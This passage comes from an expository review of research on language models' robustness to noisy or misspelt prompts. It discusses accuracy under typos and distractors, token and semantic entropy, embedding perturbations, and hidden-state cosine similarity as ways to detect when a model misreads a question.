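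Studies disagree about how much repairing a noisy prompt helps. *GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) altered school mathematics problems to resemble messy input from real users. Noise could harm open models such as Llama and Qwen, while closed models were more robust. Having models refine the problem before solving it improved results by 2–12% with prompting alone, 4–13% with training on examples and 3–25% with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. However, Zhu and colleagues found that neither spellcheckers nor rewriting the prompt, whether by the model itself or a stronger one, consistently restored accuracy.

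The disagreement may come from the different kinds of noise. The refinement in *GSM-Noise* partly involves filtering out irrelevant details, which a model can do as long as the question is still in the prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues damaged the words themselves. Zhuo and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since rewriting helped with invisible characters and moderate shuffling, which keep all the letters, but not with typos.

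### Longer prompts

Zhuo and colleagues also looked for the internal repair in the model's hidden states. They cut each problem off after successive words and measured the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy versions, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. With invisible characters, similarity stayed above 0.6 in most layers but declined as the text grew longer. They argue that a fixed rule, such as skipping every second character, would work equally well at any length, so the model must rely on something less exact.

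They also found attention heads that put most of their weight on visible characters. They illustrate these heads with Qwen3-14B, using prompts with three invisible characters after each visible one. In that setting, the model solved 0.3% of the problems, so having such heads is evidently not enough for a correct answer.

Accuracy on noisy text also fell as the text got longer. The researchers put a background story about an arcade game player before each problem, in three lengths, and then added noise to the whole text. On clean text, the longest story lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy by less than one point. With one invisible character after each visible one, accuracy was 43.4% without a story and fell to 37.0%, 28.9% and 5.2% with the three stories, from shortest to longest.

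Accuracy was even worse on shuffled text. With every eligible word shuffled, putting a story before the problem reduced accuracy from 40.7% to about 1%. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' summary that models tolerate shuffling remarkably well. Lost information can't explain the drop, because shuffling keeps every letter and the story contains nothing the model needs. Instead, the model seems to fail to find the problem among so much scrambled text.

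Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy when nothing is misspelt, but testers have to make sure that it really is irrelevant. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Apple, reported that one added clause could cut accuracy on school mathematics by up to 65%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* examined whether newer models still fail in this way. In March 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the large drops only when the test included problems in which the added clause might reasonably affect the calculation. Without those problems the effect was much smaller, so many of the original failures were probably sensible readings of an ambiguous question.

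### Typos and models from 2026

Zhu and colleagues tested two 2026 models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on prompts with one edit in each of 10% of the words. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard typos and to 56.9% with swapped letters, but only to 84.0% with fillers such as "um". GPT-5.4, with reasoning off, averaged 90.8% over four tests on clean text, 81.5% with keyboard typos and 85.8% with swapped letters.

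Damaged numbers are a likely reason that Qwen3.5-9B lost 28 points to swaps in a tenth of the words, even though the large models could read fully shuffled text. Zhu and colleagues found that damaged numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K. A model that reads 84 where the original had 48, and calculates correctly with it, has understood the prompt it was given, but its answer is still marked wrong. A fair test of stability would leave the numbers unchanged or score problems with damaged numbers separately.

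Noise reduced accuracy less on tasks that depend less on exact numbers. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 80.3% with keyboard typos and to 81.2% with swaps. In a model with 70 billion parameters, swaps lowered accuracy by 13 points on GSM8K and hardly at all on BoolQ.

Typos also lower models' accuracy in Korean, which is written by combining letters called jamo into syllable blocks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in single jamo lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-235B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite more than missing spaces did.

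### Longer reasoning

Reasoning at length before answering did not always help models cope with noise. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's average score from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning on, a loss of almost 15 points, compared with nine with reasoning off. The sample was only 100 questions, though. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, the effect of reasoning depended on the type of noise. Reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's score from 50.3% to 68.4% when 30% of the words had typos, but lowered it from 71.6% to 58.0% when every eligible word was an anagram.

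Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, approached the question mathematically. They represent the whole prompt as a single vector x, and noise as a vector δ added to it. Reasoning proceeds in steps, and each step computes a new state from the previous state and the prompt, h_k = f(h_{k−1}, x), starting from zero. They assume that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output can change only in proportion to its inputs:

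‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖

The constant γ limits how much of an existing difference survives a step, and C limits how much the prompt adds. They also assume that γ is below 1, so that old differences fade. Let ε_K be the difference that the noise makes to the state after K steps. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives a ceiling:

‖ε_K‖ ≤ [Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)] ‖δ‖

Here A is the largest possible ratio of the difference after the first step to the size of the noise. As K grows, the first term vanishes and the bracket approaches C/(1 − γ). Assume also that the answer stays the same for any difference up to some size R. Then, in the limit of endless reasoning, noise no larger than R(1 − γ)/C doesn't change the answer.

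The formula doesn't support either part of Wang and colleagues' conclusion that longer reasoning reduces the effect of noise but can never remove it. The ceiling falls as K grows only if A is larger than C/(1 − γ). Because the clean and noisy runs both start from zero, the Lipschitz condition keeps A at or below C, so the ceiling rises instead. With C = 1, A = 1 and γ = 0.5, the bracket is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two and 2 in the limit. This makes sense because each step uses the noisy prompt again. The formula also doesn't show that longer reasoning can never remove the effect, because the effect could be zero even when the ceiling is above zero.

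The experiments in the same paper give some support to the first half, although they used differently worded prompts instead of typos. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered each question under many prompts, and the researchers measured how widely the answers varied. As the number of requested reasoning steps rose from one to 16, the variation generally declined and then levelled off. The results for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-235B suggest that this doesn't always hold when words are damaged.

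### Steady averages and unsteady answers

All the results so far are averages, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters, in front of intact questions. They asked each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without. For question i, Δ_i is the change in the share of correct answers. The average of Δ_i over all questions is the usual change in accuracy. The researchers also computed instability, which ignores the direction of each change:

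INS = (1/N) Σ |Δ_i|

If one question goes from 40% correct to 60% and another from 60% to 40%, the average change is zero and the instability is 20%. Another measure is the average loss among the tenth of questions whose accuracy falls most. Because each set of 20 tries at a question gives a slightly different result, both measures would be above zero even if the added text had no effect. The researchers estimated this baseline by resampling the answers given without the added text, then subtracted it. Subtracting it reduced GPT-5.5's instability on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 4.6% to 2.4%.

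The table gives corrected results for five models on that test, in percent, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Loss in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
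| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The pseudo-words barely changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score, but it lost about 16 points on the worst tenth of questions. Some averages did change. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points when the meaningless text was added. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points.

Noise affects different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Within each model, however, the changes were not random. When the researchers split a model's answers into two halves and computed the changes separately, the halves correlated at 0.73 on average. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to be affected than clear ones. Questions that a model already answered inconsistently were affected somewhat more (a correlation of 0.21),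 but inconsistency barely predicted whether the change would be for better or worse.

Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to change some answers, although in GPT-5.4 they mostly affected different questions than 10,000 tokens did. Real web pages and earlier, unrelated questions also caused instability. Instruction tuning doesn't necessarily make answers more stable. On an older version of the test, Google's Gemma 4 12B lost 24.5 points on its worst tenth of questions before instruction tuning and 40.7 points afterwards, even though its overall accuracy had risen by 20 points.

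Flips in both directions might also explain some puzzling results with typos. *LANTERN* (2026), which tests small open models on altered versions of standard tests, reports slight gains in accuracy for some models on noisy text and finds that robustness depends on both the model and the test. A small gain could occur because slightly more answers flip from wrong to right than from right to wrong, even if the model reads misspelt text no better. Showing this would require repeated answers to each question.

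A model can understand a noisy question and still get it wrong. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang had GPT-5.5 compare GPT-5.4's right and wrong responses to questions where added text had changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the new errors were calculation mistakes, and only 6.3% came from solving a different problem from the one in the prompt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, such misreadings accounted for 19.4% of the new errors. Adding text also eliminated some misreadings, which made up 21.1% of the errors that disappeared on MMLU-Pro.

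Even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much less sensitive to noise, and at high reasoning effort its calculation errors largely disappeared. Solving the wrong problem was still common among the remaining failures.

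## Token entropy as a sign of confusion about the question

A wrong answer to a noisy question can come from a misreading, a calculation mistake or a missing fact, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The probabilities behind the answer contain more information. If noise leaves a model unsure what the question asks, several replies may be about equally likely, so the probabilities of the next token should be more spread out. Token entropy measures this spread:

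H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. Suppose only three tokens have nonzero probability. If their probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the three terms are 0.137, 0.216 and 0.216, and the entropy is 0.57 bits. If they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.57 bits, almost the maximum of 1.58 for three tokens. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens it could in theory reach about 18 bits.

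### Which tokens to measure

Every position in a response has its own entropy, so researchers have to choose where to measure it. The first answer token is a good choice when the answer is a single letter, because that token is the whole answer. In an ordinary reply, entropy at the first token may instead reflect uncertainty about how to begin. If a model splits its probability between answering the "Crance" question directly and first pointing out the misspelling, the first token has high entropy even if both kinds of reply take "Crance" to mean France.

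Averaging entropy over the whole answer dilutes the entropy at the token that matters. If "The capital of France is Paris." has seven tokens, with 2 bits of entropy at "Paris" and 0.1 at each of the others, the average is 0.37 bits. Each prediction also depends on the words before it. If the model splits its probability between two countries and then writes "France", the entropy at "Paris" may be close to zero because the country is already written.

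Averaging token entropy over the reasoning can capture uncertainty that appears before the model's answer. But the average also includes uncertainty about methods, arithmetic and phrasing, so higher entropy during reasoning could have little to do with confusion about the question.

Measuring entropy over different tokens can reverse a result. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) compared right and wrong answers from three models that reason about images, on 300 questions from each of three tests. Entropy was calculated from the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Responses that hit the length limit were excluded, which left between 175 and 300 per row. The table gives average entropy in bits. The whole response includes the reasoning and the answer.

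| Model | Test | Answer, when right | Answer, when wrong | Whole response, when right | Whole response, when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | HallusionBench | 0.137 | 0.249 | 0.393 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MathVista | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.462 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MMMU-Pro | 0.289 | 0.441 | 0.582 | 0.717 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HallusionBench | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.305 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MathVista | 0.266 | 0.285 | 0.350 | 0.438 |
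| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMMU-Pro | 0.321 | 0.419 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | HallusionBench | 0.096 | 0.055 | 0.369 | 0.537 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | MathVista | 0.113 | 0.101 | 0.398 | 0.591 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | MMMU-Pro | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.534 | 0.697 |

Over the whole response, entropy was significantly higher for wrong answers in all nine rows. Within the answer alone, it was significantly higher in only three. Five rows showed no significant difference, and for GLM-4.6V-Flash on HallusionBench, wrong answers had significantly lower entropy. When GLM answered wrongly on that test, its token predictions seem to have been less certain before the answer but more certain within it.

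HallusionBench includes images altered to contradict what a model would have learned in training. GLM's confidence, calculated from entropy, was 87.2% when it incorrectly answered a question about an altered map and 90.2% when it correctly answered almost the same question about the original map.

These are visual tasks, and the pattern may be different for text. The comparison is also between right and wrong answers, not clean and noisy questions. Difficult questions could produce both more errors and higher entropy even if the model understands all of them.

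### Unexpected tokens and different words for the same answer

Negative log-likelihood is easy to confuse with entropy, but it describes a single token:

NLL(x) = −log₂ p(x)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to three possible next tokens, the negative log-likelihood is 0.15 bits for the likely token and 4.32 bits for each unlikely one. Entropy is the average of these three values weighted by their probabilities, so it is 0.57 bits whichever token the model picks.

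Researchers can also calculate the negative log-likelihood of the prompt's tokens. A misspelling such as "Crance" will usually have a high value because it is rare, whether or not the model later recovers "France". A low average over the whole prompt doesn't show that the model understood the question either, since in GPT-2 the average can fall while the outputs diverge further from those for the clean text.

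Entropy and negative log-likelihood both depend on the exact words. "USA" and "The United States" are different strings but the same answer, as Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping from Meaning*. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced, solves this by grouping complete answers by meaning:

H_sem = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer belongs to group c. Researchers usually estimate it by asking the model the same question several times. Suppose ten attempts produce "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" three times. The entropy is 1.57 bits if these count as three different answers, but the semantic entropy is zero because they all mean the same thing. If three of the ten answers were "Lyon" instead, the semantic entropy would be 0.88 bits.

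### Does noise raise entropy?

There is a theoretical reason to expect token entropy to reflect confusion about the question. *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Verma and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as mapping the prompt to a concept, mapping that concept to the content of a response, and then putting the content into words. A prompt that leaves out details fits several concepts. As the prompt becomes more informative, fewer concepts fit, and uncertainty about the content of the response falls.

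Some entropy remains even when the prompt contains everything the model needs. Zhang and colleagues divide it into two parts:

H(Y | Z) + E

H(Y | Z) is the entropy of the response Y once its content Z is fixed, so it comes from the many ways to word the same content. E comes from imperfections in how the model gets from the prompt's concept to the response. If noise destroys information, it should add uncertainty about which question the user asked. The total entropy doesn't show how much each of these contributes.

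The proof assumes that the model has learned all three mappings perfectly, so it doesn't cover a model that assigns high probability to a wrong interpretation of the prompt. Adding irrelevant text removes nothing from the prompt, but Zhang and colleagues report that meaningful text about other concepts can also raise uncertainty.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding zero to ten distracting passages to each question. The passages were on a similar subject but didn't help answer the question. For some tests, such passages already existed. For the others, the researchers generated them with Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a model to screen out any that changed the answer or gave it away.

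The entropy of each token was calculated from its ten highest log probabilities, and an answer's final score was based on its ten highest-entropy tokens. This score rose steadily with the number of distractors on every benchmark tested. The description of the experiment omits the model and the number of questions.

The main experiments compared seven models' accuracy with and without distractors, using 2,766 questions in each condition. With similar-looking distractors, the average score over 11 tests fell from 77.8 to 48.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 72.0 to 50.2 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. These averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The effect varied between tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on the 2025 AIME. These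 comparisons don't vary the number of distractors, so they can't show whether accuracy fell in step with the rise in entropy.

Response length may explain part of that rise. A score based on a response's ten highest values tends to increase with length, because more tokens mean more chances of a high value. Lee and colleagues found that models reasoned for longer when the distractors were more similar to the question. Comparing responses of equal length would show how much of the rise remains.

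Even if all of the increase is real, it doesn't show that the models misunderstood the question. If a distracting passage names another person, a model can interpret the question correctly and still split probability between the two names. In a separate test on simple arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave much more attention to irrelevant numbers when it answered incorrectly. It may have treated those numbers as evidence, or it may have misidentified the quantity it had to find.

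*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out a task in steps and call tools such as a booking system. It separated noise in the user's request from noise that tools introduce later. User noise included vague or contradictory instructions, irrelevant details and changes of topic. Tool noise included failed calls, incomplete results and false information.

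The entropy analysis used 50 trajectories (records of an agent's attempt at a task) sampled across six scenarios. Without noise, entropy fell from step to step. It was very high at the first step when requests were noisy, and relatively high from the middle of the task onwards when tool outputs were noisy.

The timing of these increases is expected, because a user's request arrives before any tool output and later text can't affect earlier predictions. Entropy also stayed high after noisy tool outputs, which is more informative because it suggests that the agents did not resolve the uncertainty. Entropy at the first step is a poor guide to how a task will end. On τ²-bench, a test of customer service tasks, GPT-5.2 with reasoning succeeded 81% of the time without noise, 72% with noisy requests and 61% with noisy tools. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents can often use general knowledge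 to repair a poorly worded request but can't reconstruct missing facts about their surroundings. They describe the link between entropy and instability as a correlation.

High entropy can also be the right response to this kind of user noise. A vague request has several reasonable readings, so an agent that is certain of one at the first step may have understood the request less well than an agent that is less certain. Unlike "Crance", most of these requests would not lead a competent reader to a single question.

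### Confident misreadings and harmless hesitation

The misspelling "Austrlia" is one letter away from both Australia and Austria. Suppose that a model asked for "the capital of Austrlia" reads it as Austria and gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.97 and "Canberra" 0.03. The entropy is 0.19 bits. If the model reads it as Australia and the probabilities are swapped, the entropy is the same. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which tokens they belong to, so it can't be used to detect a confident misreading.

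A tester who knows the original question can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Vienna" directly. The comparison would also help explain a high entropy. If the two cities have similar probabilities, the model's output reflects both plausible readings, and it would be sensible to ask the user which country they meant.

The opposite problem arises when a model spreads probability across several good ways to say the same thing. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, which had to keep track of footballers who swap positions. At the start of its final sentence, the model gave "At" a probability of 0.252, "After" 0.222 and "Now" 0.173. All three led to the same conclusion about where one player ended up. These three tokens alone contribute 1.42 bits of entropy.

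The actual mistake came earlier, when the model wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder. It gave "left" a probability of 0.773 and the correct word, "right", 0.222, so the entropy was only about 0.8 bits. A search for high-entropy tokens would have found the harmless choice of opening word first.

Models can also be confident when almost nothing is left of the question. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng et al., 2018) showed this using input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction stays the same. The neural networks tested answered questions about paragraphs or images, or judged whether one sentence follows from another. Often only one or two words were left. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", while the network's confidence in its original answer rose from 0.78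 to 0.91. People did much worse with the shortened inputs than with the originals.

The procedure searches for deletions that preserve the prediction, so its results don't show that a typical damaged question leaves confidence unchanged. The network also still had the paragraph, which may have been enough to suggest an answer. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by training the networks to give high-entropy predictions on shortened inputs. A network can therefore learn to give high-entropy predictions on nonsense, and low entropy may only mean that it hasn't learned to.

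Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar reported a similar problem in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021). BERT, a language model from 2018, and its relatives made confident predictions on incoherent inputs. Ismailov and Asanova, Wu and colleagues, and Balepur and colleagues tested much larger models with questions shortened or removed, but they measured accuracy rather than confidence.

### One wording and the meaning behind it

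Entropy measures a model's uncertainty for one wording of a question, which may not reflect how certain the model is about the question itself. Cox and colleagues use the example "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", which a user could also phrase as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" Suppose a model always answers "Campbell-Bannerman" to one wording and "Asquith" to the other. The entropy is zero for each wording, so a researcher who tried only one would conclude that the model was certain. If the researcher tried both equally often and combined the answers, each name would have a probability of 0.5 and the entropy would be 1 bit.

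The entropy of the combined answers has two parts:

H(Y) = H(Y | θ) + I(Y; θ)

Here Y is the answer and θ is the wording of the question. H(Y | θ) is the entropy of the answer for a fixed wording, averaged over wordings. The mutual information I(Y; θ) measures how much the answer depends on the wording. In the example, H(Y | θ) is 0 and I(Y; θ) is 1 bit. If a model's answers depended only on what the question means, the mutual information would be zero, however uncertain the model was about the answer.

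Cox and colleagues tested whether sampling answers to paraphrases of a question gives better warning of wrong answers than repeating the same wording. They took 1,000 factual questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. GPT-3.5 answered each question six times, either with the same wording every time or with six different wordings. They measured how well uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is given here in percent, so 50 is no better than chance.

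| Measure of uncertainty | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, six wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 74.3 | 78.2 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 75.6 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| Spread of meanings | 79.0 | 84.9 | 66.8 | 69.6 |

The last row shows a measure that Cox and colleagues introduced. It represents each answer as a vector and calculates how widely the vectors are scattered, so answers with similar meanings count as close even if they are not identical. Paraphrasing improved this measure on both collections, but it improved plain entropy only on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, plain entropy was barely better than chance with either method.

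The researchers also added irrelevant tokens to the question and changed the general instructions that come before it. Both kinds of prompt noise made uncertainty a better guide without lowering accuracy, though paraphrasing helped more. A model's answers to several noisy versions of a question can therefore be more informative than repeated answers to one version.

Training a model to chat may make its answers depend more on the wording of the question. The researchers compared the original Llama 2 7B with its chat version, using two wordings of each TriviaQA question and six answers to each. Differences between wordings accounted for 34.0% of the spread in the original model's answers and 38.0% in the chat version's. If wording had no effect, chance alone would produce about 16.7%. On Natural Questions, the figures were 25.5% and 32.1%. These models and GPT-3.5 are old, and newer ones may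 depend less on wording.

Noisy prompts add a further difficulty, because whoever writes the paraphrases may misread the question. If a model is asked for the capital of "Austrlia", reads the name as Austria and writes six paraphrases about Austria, all six answers will probably be "Vienna", and the misreading will seem more certain than before. In an experiment, the tester can avoid this by paraphrasing the clean question and adding new typos to each version. That isn't possible with a real user's prompt, because only the noisy text is available.

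### Small changes to the embeddings

Instead of rewriting the prompt, Wen and colleagues change the numbers that represent it. They add small random numbers to all the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for the tokens of the prompt and the response, and check how much the probability of each response token changes:

S(x) = Var[log p(x | E + ε)]

E is the embeddings of all the tokens before x, ε is the random noise, and Var is the variance over 20 repetitions. A high score means the model's support for the token is fragile.

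In the football example, one such change moved the probability of "At" only from 0.252 to 0.248. It lowered the probability of the wrong word, "left", from 0.773 to 0.696 and raised that of "right" from 0.222 to 0.295. This method therefore identified the mistake, whereas entropy had flagged a harmless choice of words.

A second version replaces the random noise with a tiny change to the embeddings, chosen to make the whole response less likely. It then scores each token by how far its log probability falls. This takes only one extra forward pass and one backward pass, with the backward pass used to find the direction of the change.

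Wen and colleagues tested both versions on responses that contained a faulty step. They collected 300 such responses from each of three open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on each of two tests, one of mathematics and one of logic. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each response, and people agreed with it 93.9% of the time in a sample of 180. The researchers then checked whether that step was among the 10% of steps that each method rated most uncertain.

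Rating each step by its highest token entropy identified the wrong step in 13% to 25% of responses, depending on the model and test. Random changes to the embeddings identified it in 28% to 40%. Chosen changes did best, at 34% to 45%, but still missed most of the mistakes. On GPQA, with 100 faulty responses from each of two newer models, chosen changes identified the wrong step in 32% and 36% of responses, compared with 18% and 28% for entropy.

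Changing the embeddings also worked less well for detecting factual errors. When models wrote short biographies, comparing several responses detected false claims best, with an AUROC of 77.8 for Llama, compared with about 68 for both kinds of embedding change. Wen and colleagues suggest that false claims may have little connection to the preceding text, so disturbing that text would not affect them much.

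Some of the mistakes the method found were misreadings of the problem, which makes it promising for noisy questions. But the experiments looked for faulty reasoning steps and did not compare clean prompts with noisy ones. If a model firmly misread "Austrlia", the method's small changes to the embeddings might not alter that reading, and the score would be low. The scores are meant for ranking steps within one response, and Wen and colleagues warn that they may not be comparable between responses. A higher score after a noisy prompt than after a clean one would therefore not be enough to show that the noise had made the model less certain.

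## Comparing hidden states at the damaged word

Hidden states may reveal a confident misreading, which entropy can't. Researchers can't read meaning directly from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, but they can run the clean and noisy prompts through the same model and compare the vectors at the same word. If the model recovers "France" from "Crance", the two vectors should become more alike in later layers.

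The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two vectors, the sum runs over their matching numbers, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the sum is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of 27 degrees. Doubling every number in one vector would not change the similarity, because it depends only on the vectors' directions.

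Researchers report either the cosine similarity of two hidden states or the angle between them. David and colleagues point out that angles show small differences more clearly. For example, angles of 10 and 30 degrees correspond to similarities of 0.985 and 0.866.

### The need for a baseline

A similarity of 0.8 between two hidden states may mean nothing, even though two random vectors of 4,096 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular. Hidden states in a language model tend to point in broadly similar directions whatever the text is about. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between unrelated questions in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, a study of questions that mix two languages. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each question before comparing them. Across ten models, the average similarity ranged from 0.794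 (Aya-Expanse-8B) to 0.979 (Qwen3-30B-A3B).

They therefore rescale each similarity:

s′ = (s − μ) / (1 − μ)

Here s is the raw similarity and μ is the average for unrelated questions at the same layer. The result is 0 when two texts are as similar as unrelated questions are on average, and 1 when their vectors point the same way. If we use the overall averages above as an estimate of μ, a raw similarity of 0.95 becomes 0.76 in Aya-Expanse-8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B it becomes about −1.4, meaning the texts are less alike than unrelated questions usually are. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) proposed a simpler correction for older models, which subtracts the average similarity of randomly chosen words in the same layer.

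The baseline should also come from the same kind of position. Averaging over a whole question smooths out the differences between its words, so the figures from Park and colleagues are probably too high for single words. Busigin and Pinter provide a better comparison, from cases where Llama 2 7B had failed to put a split word such as "error" back together. Near the last layer, the hidden state at the end of the word still had a similarity of about 0.43 to that of a different word with the same final piece, such as "poor". The similarity of more than 0.6 that Zhuo and colleagues found with invisible characters is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

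The comparison also depends on the layer. *TokDrift* (2025) compares hidden states for program code before and after rewrites such as changes in spacing. Similarity was usually highest in the middle layers and dropped at the last one. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the vocabulary entry closest to each misspelt word and found the most correct matches around layer 15 of 32. They suggest that later layers may shift from representing the current word to predicting the next token. Counting a match in any layer, rather than only in the best one, raised the share of recovered words from about 40% to 66%.

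### Following a scrambled word through the layers

People can often read a word whose inner letters are out of order as long as the first and last letters stay in place, an effect known as typoglycemia. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, investigated how three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters handle such words. At each layer, they calculated a reconstruction score:

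score(L) = cos(x_o(L), x_s(L))

Here x_o(L) is the hidden state at the intact word after layer L, and x_s(L) is the hidden state at the last token of the scrambled word. The comparison uses the last token because that is where the model can combine all the word's pieces.

The sentences came from SQuAD, a standard reading comprehension test. Out of 20,000 samples, 7,556 met the researchers' conditions, which included a target word of at least ten letters that was a single token when intact. The researchers varied two things, each in five steps from 0 to 100%, which made 25 combinations:

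- The scramble ratio is the share of the word's inner letters that they shuffled. At 50%, "relationship" became "relatinioshp", with "onshi" rearranged into "niosh".
- Context integrity is the share of the surrounding words that they kept. They replaced the others with underscores, since deleting them would have shortened the sentence.

With no scrambling and the full context, the score stayed near 1 in every layer. With any scrambling, the hidden state at the first layer was unrelated to that of the intact word, but the score then generally rose from layer to layer. By the last layer, the score had recovered almost completely for words with a quarter of their inner letters shuffled, but reached only about 0.5 for fully scrambled words. The size of this gap is uncertain because Wang and colleagues also put it at 30%, which would place the lightly scrambled words between 0.7 and 0.8 rather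 than near 1.

A score of 0.5 is also hard to interpret, because the study gives no baseline for unrelated words. If the baseline were close to the 0.43 that Busigin and Pinter found for a wrong word, the model would have recovered very little from fully scrambled words. But that figure comes from a different model and a slightly earlier layer. An average of 0.5 could also combine high scores for words the model recognised with low scores for words it didn't.

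### Does the score track what the model does?

To check the score, Wang and colleagues compared it with changes in the model's completions. They measured how far the probabilities of completions for the scrambled prompt differed from those for the intact one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log[p(v) / q(v)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The researchers took each word at two levels of scrambling and checked whether the level with the lower score also had the larger divergence. The share of pairs that fit this pattern rose steeply even for small differences in scrambling and approached 100% at the largest difference.

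Much of that result follows from the design. The pairs that are furthest apart compare a fully scrambled word with the intact word. The intact word has a score of 1 and a divergence of 0 because its prompt is compared with itself, so almost any scrambled version will fit the pattern. With five levels, the intact word appears in one of the four possible pairs at the smallest difference, one of three at the next, one of two at the next, and the only pair at the largest. The share would therefore rise even if the score were useless for comparing scrambled words with each other.

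Heavier scrambling could also lower the score and, separately, change the completions. A better test would be to compare equally scrambled words and check whether those with higher scores also have more similar completions.

Busigin and Pinter's results are more convincing because every letter in their split words was correct. They ranked the splits by how similar the hidden state near the last layer was to that of the intact word. In the top fifth, where similarity averaged 0.97, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word in 78% of cases. In the bottom fifth, where similarity averaged 0.65, it was the same in 24% of cases. Similarity could vary widely between splits of the same word. For "shown", it was 0.96 when the word was split into "sh" and "own" but 0.29 when it was split into "show" and "n".

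In all twelve models tested, the link between similarity and prediction was strongest near the second-to-last layer and fell sharply at the last. A strong link is expected at that depth, because the model computes its prediction from the same vector only one layer later. The result shows that similarity is a good guide to what the model predicts right after the word, but it doesn't show whether the model goes on to answer a question correctly.

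### How much the context helps

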